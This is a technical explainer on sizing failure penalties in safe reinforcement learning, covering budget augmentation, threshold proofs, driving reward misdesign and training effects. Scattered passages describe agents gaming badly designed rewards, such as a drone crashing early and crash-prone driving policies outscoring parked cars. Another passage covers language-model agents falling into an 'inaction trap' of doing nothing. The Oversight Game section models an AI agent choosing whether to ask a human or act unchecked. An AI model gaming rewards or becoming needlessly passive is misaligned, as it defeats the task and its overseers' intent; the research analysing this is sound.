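Xu and Alrifaee trained simulated cars to cross a four-way intersection and scored each policy over 60 seconds. A policy gained 1 point for each car that reached its exit and lost 1 for each collision, with a small deduction for uncomfortable driving. Across many settings of each penalty, the average score was 7.2 with the barrier penalty, −2.3 with the time-to-collision penalty and −2.8 with the distance penalty. With the best setting of each, the scores were 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5. Most of the barrier penalty's advantage over the time-to-collision penalty therefore came from easier tuning, which is still useful to a designer who can't do many training runs. However, calculating ψ requires a model of how the cars move, even though the agent learns without one.

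### Charging when a budget runs out

Some constraints allow a limited total of violation in each run. Suppose the cart on the long track may spend 3 seconds above the speed limit. Its distance and speed don't reveal how much of this allowance is left, so a policy that sees only those two numbers can't tell whether it may still speed. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and changes after each step according to

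z′ = (z − c)/γ

where c is the cost of that step and γ is the discount factor for costs. They formulate the task in terms of costs to minimise. In terms of rewards, the agent receives its normal reward while z ≥ 0 and −n on every step once z is negative, where n is a large number.

If n is infinite, an optimal policy stays within the budget with probability 1, provided that some policy can. An algorithm can't train on infinite rewards, so it uses a finite n. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite problem as n grows. The method changes only the state and the reward, so it works with any standard learning algorithm. A policy trained with starting budgets chosen randomly from a range can later run with any budget in that range. As with a CMDP, a budget of zero turns the requirement into a state constraint.

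Dividing by γ at each step makes an unspent budget grow, because later violations count for less in a discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 3 becomes 8.2 after 100 steps without a violation, enough for 8 consecutive seconds of speeding. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) tracks the undiscounted total instead, and its agent performed substantially worse with the discounted one.

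They also criticise the flat penalty. Once the budget is gone, the agent receives −n on every remaining step whatever it does, so it has no reason to limit further violations. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to charge a run that exceeds its budget. With a budget of 3 seconds, the total charges are as follows, where λ is a weight and K is a fixed amount.

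| Seconds above the speed limit | Charge on the whole cost | Fixed charge | Charge on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4λ | K | λ |
| 13 | 13λ | K | 10λ |

Each charge corresponds to a different constraint. Jiang and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under the fixed charge is also optimal when the constraint limits the probability of exceeding the budget, and that the charge on the excess corresponds to a limit on the average excess. With a large enough λ, the charge on the whole cost keeps the expected cost within the budget. But the designer chooses only the weight, and it is hard to know in advance which limit on the probability or excess that weight corresponds to.

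In a later paper, *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues schedule the budget over training to reduce violations while the agent learns, a method known as Simmer. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) uses the same update for z while a language model writes an answer, with a safety cost for each new piece of text.

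### Charging for the average

Another family of methods leaves individual runs alone and penalises the policy's expected total cost J_c when it exceeds the limit d. The agent then maximises

J_r − η φ(J_c − d)

where J_r is the expected return, η is a weight and φ is the shape of the penalty. This matches the form of a CMDP, and with a suitable φ the agent pays nothing while its average cost is within the limit. The per-step charge βc, by contrast, applies to every violation, including those that the budget allows.

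*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) compares several penalty shapes. The IPO algorithm uses a logarithm, which makes the penalty grow without bound as the average cost rises towards the limit. P3O uses max(0, J_c − d), the linear penalty from the example with one variable. It is also exact once its weight is large enough, although the practical algorithm has to estimate J_c from samples. Hazra and colleagues' own method also gives a small, bounded bonus for staying below the limit, so that the pressure on the policy builds up gradually. The bonus can make the policy too cautious. In the example with one variable, their shape with a weight of 4 gives x = 0.63, whereas the linear penalty with the same weight gives exactly 1.

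*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses a quadratic penalty, scaled by how strongly a change in the policy affects the cost. Because a quadratic penalty alone would leave a small violation, *CSPO* combines it with a second weight that adjusts itself during training.

All of these shapes give the same penalty to two policies with the same average cost. Suppose the cart has a bumper that survives impacts of up to 2 metres per second, and the cost of an impact is the square of its speed. Under one policy, the cart touches the wall at 1 metre per second in every run, for a cost of 1. Under another, it stops safely in 24 runs out of 25 and hits the wall at 5 metres per second in the remaining one, for a cost of 25. Both policies have an expected cost of 1, so both receive the same penalty φ(1 − d), whatever φ and d are, even though only the second ever wrecks the cart.

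Penalizing each run separately helps if the penalty starts at the level of cost that does damage. Suppose the penalty for each run counts only cost above 4, the most the bumper can take. The first policy then incurs no penalty, and the second incurs 21 in one run out of 25, or 0.84 on average. A per-run penalty proportional to the cost doesn't help, because its average is β for both policies.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared two versions of the same agent on a benchmark task in which a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per run. They trained one version with a limit on the average cost and the other with a limit on the average excess over the budget. The first met its limit, with an average cost of 24.4, but 36 per cent of its runs went over budget, and those runs had an average cost of 46. The second went over budget in 9 per cent of its runs, and those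 runs had an average cost of 31. Its return was only slightly lower, at 33.3 compared with 34.0.

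## How large must the penalty be, and what happens below that size?

A penalty deters a violation only if it costs the agent more than the violation gains. For the cart, the gain is small. Under full acceleration, it reaches the mark in the fifth second and hits the wall in the sixth, while the best safe run reaches the mark in the sixth. Let p be a one-off charge for hitting the wall. With γ = 0.99, the crashing run has a return of

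0.99⁴ − 0.99⁵p

and the safe run has a return of 0.99⁵. The safe run is better once p exceeds 1/0.99 − 1, or about 0.0101. The change at this threshold is abrupt. With a charge of 0.009 the optimal policy crashes in every run, and with a charge of 0.011 it never crashes, because an optimal policy takes the action with the higher value however small the difference.

This calculation requires knowing when the cart reaches the mark and the wall under each policy. The designer of a model-free agent usually doesn't know these times, so researchers have looked for thresholds that require less information.

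### The cost of delay

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* derives a sufficient penalty from the range of the rewards, the discount factor and the longest possible delay before a violation. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to a state from which one is inevitable, and the derivation assumes that a violation follows any unsafe action within H steps. After the violation, the agent stays in the failed state forever and incurs the penalty C at every step.

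The proof compares two extremes. At best, an unsafe action brings the maximum reward r_max for H steps before the losses begin, for a return of

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leaves the agent able to stay safe forever, so at worst it brings the minimum reward r_min at every step, for a return of r_min/(1 − γ). The worst safe action therefore beats the best unsafe one if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

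The table gives the result for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. Losing C at every step from failure onward is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure, or 100C here.

| Steps before failure (H) | Weight of a penalty H steps away | Minimum charge per step (C) | Equivalent single charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,100 |

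Discounting multiplies a penalty that arrives H steps after the agent's choice by γᴴ, so the designer has to scale the penalty up by 1/γᴴ to compensate. With γ = 0.99, this factor doubles with every 69 steps of delay. No run can earn more than 100 in total with these rewards, so a delay of 500 steps calls for a single penalty of about 150 times the largest possible return.

The delay H is a number of decisions, not a length of time. Suppose failure takes up to 5 seconds. A controller that acts 10 times a second has H = 50 and needs C = 0.65. If an engineer raises the rate to 100 times a second and leaves γ at 0.99, H becomes 500 and the required C rises to 151. Raising γ to 0.999 as well brings the required C back to 0.65.

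The required penalty depends on the level of the rewards as well as their range. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1, each C in the table goes up by 1. With a smaller penalty, the agent could benefit from failing because it would avoid further negative rewards, like the drone that crashes early to avoid losing a point every second.

For the cart, the bound is sufficient but far from tight. The longest delay occurs when the cart accelerates from state (10, 3) to (6, 4) and then brakes for three seconds until it hits the wall, so H = 4. The paper defines its H from the doomed state, which would give 3, but its proof needs the extra step. C must then exceed 0.041, equivalent to a single penalty of 4.1, which is about 400 times the penalty needed at the start of the cart's track. The bound is this large because it has to cover an agent that earns 1 at every step until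 it crashes and nothing if it stays safe. The cart earns a single point either way, and crashing only lets it earn that point one second sooner.

Even r_min and r_max may be unknown at the start, so the paper's algorithm recomputes C during training from the lowest and highest rewards observed so far. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same argument to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. It uses the delay to calculate how much it must lower the reward critic's estimates for unsafe actions, without changing the reward.

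### A finite threshold and what raises it

Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result for systems without randomness. Suppose there is an upper limit T on the number of steps between leaving the viability kernel and failing. Then some finite penalty makes every optimal controller both safe and optimal for the constrained problem, and every larger penalty does so too. This is an exact penalty, like the linear one in the example with one variable. In their setting, failure ends the run and incurs a single charge p. A sufficient charge is anything above

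p* = [ R_out(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

R_out is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, so the first term is the most the agent can collect between leaving the kernel and failing. R_leave is the highest reward for any step that ends outside the kernel, and R_stay is the lowest for any step that ends inside it. Their difference is the largest immediate gain from leaving. V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy, which is the least the agent might give up by leaving. The bracket is therefore an upper limit on the agent's net gain from leaving, before the penalty is counted. Dividing it by γᵀ compensates for the delay before the penalty arrives.

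For the cart, T is 3 and the rewards are 0 and 1. V_min is 0 because a cart that has stopped beyond the mark receives no further reward. The formula gives a threshold of about 5.1, which is close to the 4.1 from the other bound and about as far above the penalty actually required.

Increasing the penalty beyond the threshold doesn't make the optimal policy more cautious. A safe run never incurs the penalty, so its return doesn't depend on the penalty's size. Massiani and colleagues describe the constrained problem as an unconstrained one restricted to the kernel. Once the penalty is large enough to keep the agent there, increasing it only lowers the values of states that the agent no longer enters.

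Poorly placed rewards can greatly raise the threshold. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite with a thruster that pushes it towards or away from the body it orbits. The satellite fails if its distance from the body drops to 1 or reaches 15, and its task is to stay at rest at a distance of 10. They use a discount factor of 0.6, so a penalty nine steps away is discounted to 1 per cent of its size.

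| Reward at each step | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at rest at distance 10, otherwise 0 | Any above 0 |
| 1 between distances 9 and 11 at any speed, otherwise 0 | 111 |
| −1 at speeds of 2 or more, minus the square of the thrust | 136 |

With the first reward, only a satellite that can stay safe earns anything, so failing brings no gain. With the second, a satellite moving too fast to be saved can still collect reward as it passes through the target zone. The third subtracts reward from a satellite that is correcting its course inside the kernel, and failure ends those losses.

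Massiani and colleagues also tried a penalty of 1 with the target-zone reward. Most doomed states had low values, but some had higher values than states inside the kernel. An undersized penalty can therefore produce a controller that is safe from some starting points but not others, and testing only a few starting points could miss the unsafe ones.

The cart's reward has the same flaw as the target zone, because passing the mark at 5 metres per second earns as much as reaching it at 2. If the designer rewarded the cart only for reaching the mark slowly enough to stop before the wall, the crashing run would earn nothing, and any positive penalty would be enough.

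A larger discount factor reduces the effect of delay but can raise the threshold. In another example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot at the edge of a shelf can drive to a resting place at the far end, which takes 5 seconds and loses 1 point per second. It can also drive off the edge, gain 1 point during a one-second fall, and break. A reward t seconds away has weight e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ means a more far-sighted agent. Their formula gives these thresholds.

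| τ (seconds) | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,405 |
| 0.2 | 59 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 5.4 |
| No discounting | 6 |

At τ = 0.1, almost none of the penalty's weight remains after the one-second fall. At τ = 10, about 90 per cent remains, but so does most of the loss from driving to safety. Without discounting, driving to safety loses 5 points and falling gains 1, so the penalty must exceed 6.

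Massiani and colleagues conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalize the earlier one. That means penalizing the robot for going over the edge rather than for hitting the floor. Similarly, the cart should incur the penalty on leaving the viability kernel, but a designer could only arrange this by knowing where the kernel ends.

### Slow failures and inexact values

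Both results require an upper limit on the time to failure, which some models lack. For example, a pendulum's motor may be able to hold it up only within a certain angle. Past that angle the pendulum falls, and the closer it starts to the angle, the longer the fall takes. In an idealised model the fall can take arbitrarily long, so no value of T covers every doomed state. Massiani and colleagues note that such predictions often don't match what engineers observe, and suggest using models that change abruptly at the boundary when real failures are quick.

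Both results also rely on comparing exact optimal values, which a neural network only approximates. Training that lowers the network's output for a doomed state can also lower it for a similar state inside the kernel. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety when values are approximated. Large penalties can also make learning harder.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* extends its guarantee to an uncertain model of the system. For each state and action, the model predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one. The agent calculates values by assuming that the worst state in the set always follows. If the set always contains the true next state, these pessimistic values are never too high. In that case, if at least one action in a state has a pessimistic value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest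 pessimistic value is safe.

The guarantee does not hold in states where no action reaches that level. This is likely to happen far from the training data, because the predicted sets are large there. The paper's practical algorithm uses the average over several learned models instead of the worst case, which was probably too conservative and hindered exploration.

### Thresholds when failure is a matter of chance

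With randomness, the safest available policy may still fail sometimes. The penalty then has to make a difference in the probability of failure outweigh a difference in reward. If the riskier policy earns ΔG more on average and fails more often by a probability of ΔP, the safer one has the higher return only when

p > ΔG/ΔP

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, put limits on both quantities for undiscounted tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, a range that includes zero. Let D be the largest expected number of steps in a run, over all starting states and policies. The gain ΔG can then be at most D(R_max − R_min). Let K be the smallest difference in risk between two policies, where the difference for each pair comes from the state in which it is largest. The Minmax penalty replaces the reward for entering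 an unsafe state with

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max)D/K }

Any reward below this value makes the optimal policy as safe as possible. Taken literally, the definition gives K = 0 for any task with two equally safe routes, so K has to be the smallest nonzero difference.

The example is a chain of four states. From the start, one action leads to an unsafe state, and the other leads to a waiting state, from which the next step reaches the goal. Every step costs 1. If nothing is random and entering the unsafe state has no extra cost, the agent goes there, because that route costs 1 and the route to the goal costs 2. Here D = 2 and K = 1, so the formula gives −2. This is the exact threshold, since the agent prefers the goal once entering the unsafe state costs more than 2 in total.

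Now suppose each move goes wrong with probability 0.4. When a move from the start goes wrong, the agent ends up in the state it did not choose. When a move from the waiting state goes wrong, the agent stays where it is. The safer action now ends in the unsafe state in 40 per cent of runs, and the riskier one in 60 per cent. K falls to 0.2 while D is still 2, so the formula gives −10.

*ROSARL* also states that any penalty below the threshold produces an unsafe optimal policy. This is true of the chain without randomness but not in general. In the random version, with a penalty of c for entering the unsafe state, the safer action has an average cost of 1.6 + 0.4c and the riskier one 1.07 + 0.6c. The safer action is better once c exceeds about 2.7, well below the threshold of 10. The paper's own plots also contradict the claim. When the probability of a wrong move is close to 0.5, leaving out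 the factor D makes the penalty about half as large, yet it still produces the safest policy.

An even simpler counterexample is a single choice between a goal worth 1 and an unsafe state. With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives a penalty of −1, but −0.5 is enough to make the agent choose the goal. The abstract of a later paper on the method, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), no longer describes the penalty as an exact bound.

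An agent can't easily measure D or K, so the algorithm in both papers uses the difference between the agent's lowest and highest estimated state values, which stands in for D(R_max − R_min) and leaves out K. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that the penalty still adapts to randomness, because each accidental entry into an unsafe state lowers the value estimates and so increases the penalty. In a grid world with lava, the learned penalty grew as they made the agent's moves less reliable.

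They also tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. A collision gave a reward of −1 and ended the run. A standard policy-gradient algorithm learned a risky policy, whose runs earned high rewards but were short and likely to end in a collision. Two algorithms for CMDPs learned similar policies, even with a cost budget of zero. Replacing the −1 with the learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns.

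If ΔP can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty is large enough for every pair of policies. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, therefore assume a margin. In their setting, an AI agent decides at each step whether to act or to ask, and a human decides whether to trust it or to check. Each question costs c_ask, each check costs c_over, and each unsafe action costs λ. They assume that every policy which is not perfectly safe commits a violation with probability at least η. Their theorem states that all optimal policies are safe if

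λ > (c_ask + c_over) / [(1 − γ)η]

The numerator divided by 1 − γ is the discounted reward lost by asking and checking at every step, which is the most that a safe policy can lose. According to the proof, an unsafe policy loses at least λη. In the paper's grid world, asking and checking each reduce the reward by 0.1 and γ is 0.99, so the threshold is 20/η. The paper's penalty of 50 would exceed this threshold for any η above 0.4, ignoring a small deduction at each step.

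However, the proof ignores the discounting of λ. Suppose asking and checking once at the start lowers the return by 0.2 in total and prevents a violation that would otherwise be certain 500 steps later. With η = 1, the threshold is 20. But a penalty of 25 has a discounted value of only 0.16 at the start, which is less than 0.2, so the optimal policy skips the question and commits the violation. Also dividing the threshold by γᵀ, where T is the latest step at which the violation can happen, corrects this. In this example, the threshold rises from 20 to about 3,000.

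The margin is also a strong assumption. In the example, an agent that is allowed to randomise can ask with a probability of 99.9 per cent, or 99.99 per cent, and bring its risk arbitrarily close to zero without being perfectly safe. The assumption is more plausible for policies that don't randomise. A finite problem has only finitely many of these, so one of them has the smallest non-zero risk.

### When every policy carries some risk

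In a system without randomness, a designer who is unsure of the threshold can, at least in theory, choose a much larger penalty. This doesn't work if every policy has some chance of failing. Suppose a useful policy has an average return of 100 before penalties and a 1.0 per cent risk of failure, and a useless one has a return of 0 and a 0.9 per cent risk.

| Penalty for failure | Useful policy | Useless policy |
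|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | −9 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −90 |
| 100,000 | −900 | −900 |
| 1,000,000 | −9,900 | −9,000 |

The two policies swap rank at a penalty of 100,000. Above that, the agent gives up all of its reward to cut the risk of failure by a tenth of a percentage point. If the useful policy earned a million instead of 100, the same would happen at a larger penalty. The penalty now determines how much reward the agent will give up to reduce the risk of failure, so making it larger "to be safe" can change which policy is best.

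The cart on the wet track, where the brakes slip in one second out of a hundred, is in this position. To earn its reward, the cart has to reach the mark, 2 metres from the wall, at 1 metre per second or faster. If the brakes then slip twice in a row, it hits the wall. Every policy that reaches the mark therefore has at least a 1 in 10,000 risk of hitting the wall. Once the penalty exceeds about 10,200, the optimal policy is never to leave the start. This would happen if a designer multiplied the dry-track threshold by two million as a precaution.

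Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to random systems in which some controller can avoid failure under every possible disturbance. Where no such controller exists, they expect penalties to make the policy worse at its task, and they recommend a limit on risk instead. A fixed penalty is a poor substitute for such a limit because it discourages risk without capping it.

### Penalties in published driving research

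In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how large the penalties in published work were. They reviewed 19 papers that train driving agents by reinforcement learning and studied ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, so they had to ask the researchers behind the other nine. Without these details, a reader can't calculate any of the thresholds above.

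The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed a higher return.

A more demanding test looks for the crash rate at which a reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. Suppose a policy completes a trip with probability q and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the q at which

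G(parked) = q G(completed) + (1 − q) G(crashed)

where G is the undiscounted return. At that point there are q/(1 − q) completed trips for every crash, and the crashed trip covers half the distance, so the car travels

[q/(1 − q) + 0.5] × trip length

per collision. Take a 10-kilometre trip with a reward of 1 per kilometre and a collision penalty of 20. A completed trip has a return of 10, a crashed one has 5 − 20 = −15, and a parked car has 0. The indifference point is q = 0.6, or 20 kilometres per collision. A policy that crashes every 21 kilometres would therefore have a higher return than leaving the car parked. With this simple reward, the distance in kilometres always equals the penalty, so requiring 100,000 kilometres between collisions would take a penalty of 100,000.

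Knox and colleagues compared the nine reward functions with estimates of how often human drivers in the United States crash. Under even the most cautious one, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16–17-year-olds would have been acceptable. Their estimate assumes that being drunk multiplies the risk of a crash by 37, so that policy would crash about 74,000 times as often as sober drivers of the same age. The comparison isn't fair to one of the nine, which came from work on a racing game.

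The way researchers chose the rewards helps to explain these results. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. This favours penalties that help a particular algorithm learn, and researchers may never consider what crash rate is acceptable. At least 13 of the 19 papers also added rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or passing other vehicles. A car can collect many of these rewards before crashing, so a larger penalty is needed to deter crashes, as with the satellite's target zone.

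One argument for small penalties is that a severe one may teach a poor driver not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a more capable policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. That value must still be based on the risk people would accept on the road.

Newer work can have the same weakness. In the intersection score that Xu and Alrifaee used in 2026, a collision cancels only one successful crossing. Ignoring the small deduction for discomfort, a policy with 100 successful crossings and 99 collisions would score higher than one that left every car parked. The score may be adequate for comparing training penalties, which is how they used it, but it would be a poor guide to whether a car should drive at all.

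### Violations that nobody measured

Even a penalty of the right size covers only the violations that its designer thought to measure. Knox and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for progress towards its destination, with no reward term for the passengers' experience. The car may learn to accelerate and brake harshly, and a larger collision penalty would not correct this unless the harsh driving also caused collisions.

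The omission can be harder to spot in an open-ended task. In one scenario that Overman and Bayati use to train language models, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. but doesn't say when the access should end. The penalty is 40 for letting in the wrong people and another 40 for granting access that lasts too long, while a question and a check together carry a penalty of 6. If the designer had thought only of uninvited guests, asking about the end time would have lost the assistant 6 points and avoided no penalty, however large the penalty for letting in the wrong people was.

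## What does a very large penalty do to learning?

Raising a penalty beyond the threshold doesn't change the optimal policy, but in practice large penalties often slow learning down or spoil it. Massiani and colleagues, who prove the threshold result, warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Their theorem is about the optimal policy, which the agent still has to find from limited samples, usually with a neural network that only approximates the values.

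### Rare penalties and noisy estimates

Suppose a policy crashes in 1 per cent of its runs, and each crash has a penalty of 1,000. The penalty lowers the average return by 10. But each run loses either nothing or 1,000, so the standard deviation is

1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.5

The average over n runs has a standard error of 99.5/√n. The agent needs about 39,600 runs to reduce this to 0.5, which is low enough to detect a difference of a few points in task reward. With a penalty of 10, it needs four runs if nothing else varies between them.

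A larger penalty doesn't make the crash risk harder to estimate, because the penalty's mean and standard deviation grow in proportion. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves a related result for policy gradients. If all of the reward comes from an event with probability ε, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single sample's gradient is at most √ε, whatever the size of the reward. For a 1 per cent crash risk, this limit is 0.1. A larger penalty does make the task reward harder to learn from, because the task reward stays the same size while the noise around it grows. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, lists the magnitude of the reward as one of two factors that greatly affect the variance of the gradient estimate.

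If one run in a batch of 100 crashes, a penalty of 1,000 lowers the batch's mean return by 10. If the update uses that mean as its baseline, the crashed run gets a weight of about −990 and each of the others about +10. The simple policy-gradient formula applies the weight of −990 to every action in the crashed run, including sensible ones that the agent took long before the crash.

### A cliff in the value function

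At the edge of the viability kernel, the value function drops sharply. In state (7, 4), the cart can still stop before the wall, and the state's value is 0.99. In state (6, 4), the cart can't stop in time, and with a penalty of 1,000 the state's value is about −979. A table can store both values exactly, but a neural network computes them from the same weights and tends to smooth out the drop.

An error of 1 per cent of this drop is 9.8, about ten times what the cart can earn in a whole run. If the error lowers the value of (7, 4) to −8.8, the cart will avoid the fastest safe route. If the low values also spread to the slower routes, staying at the start and earning nothing will have the highest estimated value. With a penalty of 1, the same percentage error would be only 0.01.

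*CACTO-BIC* (2026) shows this smoothing in a problem with a one-dimensional state and a jump in the value function. The trained critic replaced the jump with a slope, and its estimates near the jump were too high or too low. The problem had no failure penalty, so it doesn't show the effect of a penalty's size. The smoothing can also help, because the slope gives the policy a gradient toward the better side.

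Critics usually learn by minimising the squared error, which gives rare large penalties even more influence. An error of 1,000 on one sample adds as much to the total as an error of 1 on each of a million samples. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) examines this effect with a two-link pendulum and a robot arm, whose rewards include a penalty on squared velocity. When this penalty was not capped, rare high-speed samples strongly influenced the critic, and its error was much larger than with a cap. Capping only this penalty prevented the collapse in performance that otherwise occurred when its weight was large.

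### When software rescales the reward

Many implementations rescale rewards before learning from them, partly to cope with very large penalties. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) trains a controller for a power grid at risk of starting wildfires. When a line fails, the penalty is orders of magnitude larger than the cost of a typical step, which makes the critic's targets hard to learn. The software therefore standardizes the rewards in each run by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

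Rescaling the rewards keeps the numbers manageable, but it can also shrink the task reward. Suppose a run has 100 steps, with ordinary rewards of 0 and 1 occurring equally often, and one step on which the agent crashes. The table shows the rewards after rescaling.

| Penalty for the crash | Gap between an ordinary reward of 1 and one of 0 | Reward on the crash step |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 2.00 | – |
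| 10 | 0.86 | −8.98 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −9.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | −9.95 |

Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 leaves the rescaled reward on the crash step almost unchanged and makes the gap between good and poor ordinary steps ten times smaller. A designer who raises the penalty to make crashes more serious therefore mainly makes the task harder to learn from any run that contains a crash.

Clipping has the opposite effect. If the software limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1, penalties of 5 and 1,000 both become 1. The agent can still learn from the task reward, but the penalty may be below the threshold without the designer noticing.

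A gentler option is to compress the critic's targets and leave the rewards unchanged. The symlog function replaces a number x with ln(1 + |x|) and keeps its sign, so −1,000 becomes −6.9 and 1 becomes 0.7. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an earlier finding that this was especially helpful on Atari video games when reward clipping was off. Compressing the targets makes the critic easier to train, but the policy update still uses the full-sized penalty.

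### Learning to stand still

An agent makes many mistakes at the start of training, and a large penalty can teach it to stop attempting the task. Suppose the cart reaches the mark in every run, which earns a reward of 1, but hits the wall afterwards in 5 per cent of them. Ignoring discounting, its average return is 0.5 with a penalty of 10 and −49 with a penalty of 1,000. A cart that never leaves the start has a return of 0. With the larger penalty, moving is better than standing still only if the cart crashes in fewer than one run in a thousand. The cart could get that good with practice, but it gets none while it stands still. Once all its runs have the same return, a policy-gradient method has no differences in return to learn from.

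Penalties can teach an agent to do nothing, a failure that Li and Shi (2026) call the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They train language-model agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks, and compare several attempts at the same task to decide which actions to reinforce. Early in training, every attempt may fail. The attempts then differ only in their penalties, and the easiest way to avoid penalties is not to act. When Li and Shi removed the reward for completing the task but kept the penalty, the success rate fell to zero on every random seed.

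Li and Shi consider the trap a design error, not an inherent flaw of penalties. Their agents keep the reward for the outcome, lose reward only for specific bad actions, and gain some for the correct alternative. They also learn from a few demonstrations, so they encounter correct behaviour early. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a penalty for destructive commands reduced violations from 3.7 to 0.7 per run. With the penalty, the agent took about 13 productive actions per run, up from 4, so it hadn't simply become passive. It rarely completed the tasks either way, with success rates of 10 and 12 per cent.

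*Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that penalizing each collision often makes a robot navigate too cautiously, which limits how often it reaches its goal. A large penalty for failing to finish, rather than for a dangerous action, had a similar effect in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), where a group of agents had to collect data and then move to their final locations. Over 30 trials, agents took an average of 106 steps with a large terminal penalty, 28 with no penalty, and 18 with a penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. Runs that never finished were counted as taking the maximum number of steps.

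Ending a run at the first collision makes exploration harder still, because the agent has to start again before it can practise the difficult part. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) allows a robot several collisions per run, so it can retry the same obstacle. In simulation, the robot needed less experience to reach a given success rate, and allowing a small number of collisions gave the most consistent gains.

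### Experiments with different penalty sizes

Petsagkourakis and colleagues, who trained their bioreactor controller in 2020, wrote that a penalty weight that is too large makes the policy overly conservative, while one that is too small makes it ignore the constraints. They set the weight to 10 and relied on the back-offs, the margins inside each limit, for extra safety. With the back-offs, the final product concentration was 0.159, about 8 per cent lower than the 0.172 reached without them, but the controller without back-offs violated both limits. They didn't report how other weights would have performed.

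Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested rewards between 0 and −5 for entering lava in a grid world. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 on every step, and a random action replaced its chosen one in a quarter of steps. It used tabular Q-learning, explored with random actions 10 per cent of the time, and trained for 10,000 runs. They averaged the results over 70 repetitions. Small penalties produced policies that often ended in the lava, while larger ones made the agent safer but slowed convergence.

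A table stores each value separately, so smearing can't explain the delay. Noise is a more likely cause. With a step size of 0.1, a single slip into the lava lowers the chosen action's entry by about a tenth of the penalty, even if the action was a good choice and the agent was unlucky. For a penalty of 5, that is a drop of 0.5, half the reward for reaching the goal. The agent then needs many more visits to correct the entry.

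*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) tested a much wider range of penalties. The agent's only goal is to visit states and actions as evenly as possible while keeping its expected cost within a limit. The penalty is β times the square of the excess cost. The table shows roughly how many training epochs the agent needed in a grid world.

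| Weight β | Epochs to convergence |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2,200 |
| 0.01 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 7,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 |

Once β was large enough to enforce the limit, increasing it further mainly slowed convergence and barely changed the final policy's performance. Weights from 10 to 200 gave a similar result on a simulated cart with a pole. Large penalties did less harm here than the examples above might suggest, since a 20,000-fold increase in β made training less than five times as long. However, Wolf and colleagues penalize the average cost over a batch of runs, so a single crash doesn't produce one enormous negative reward.

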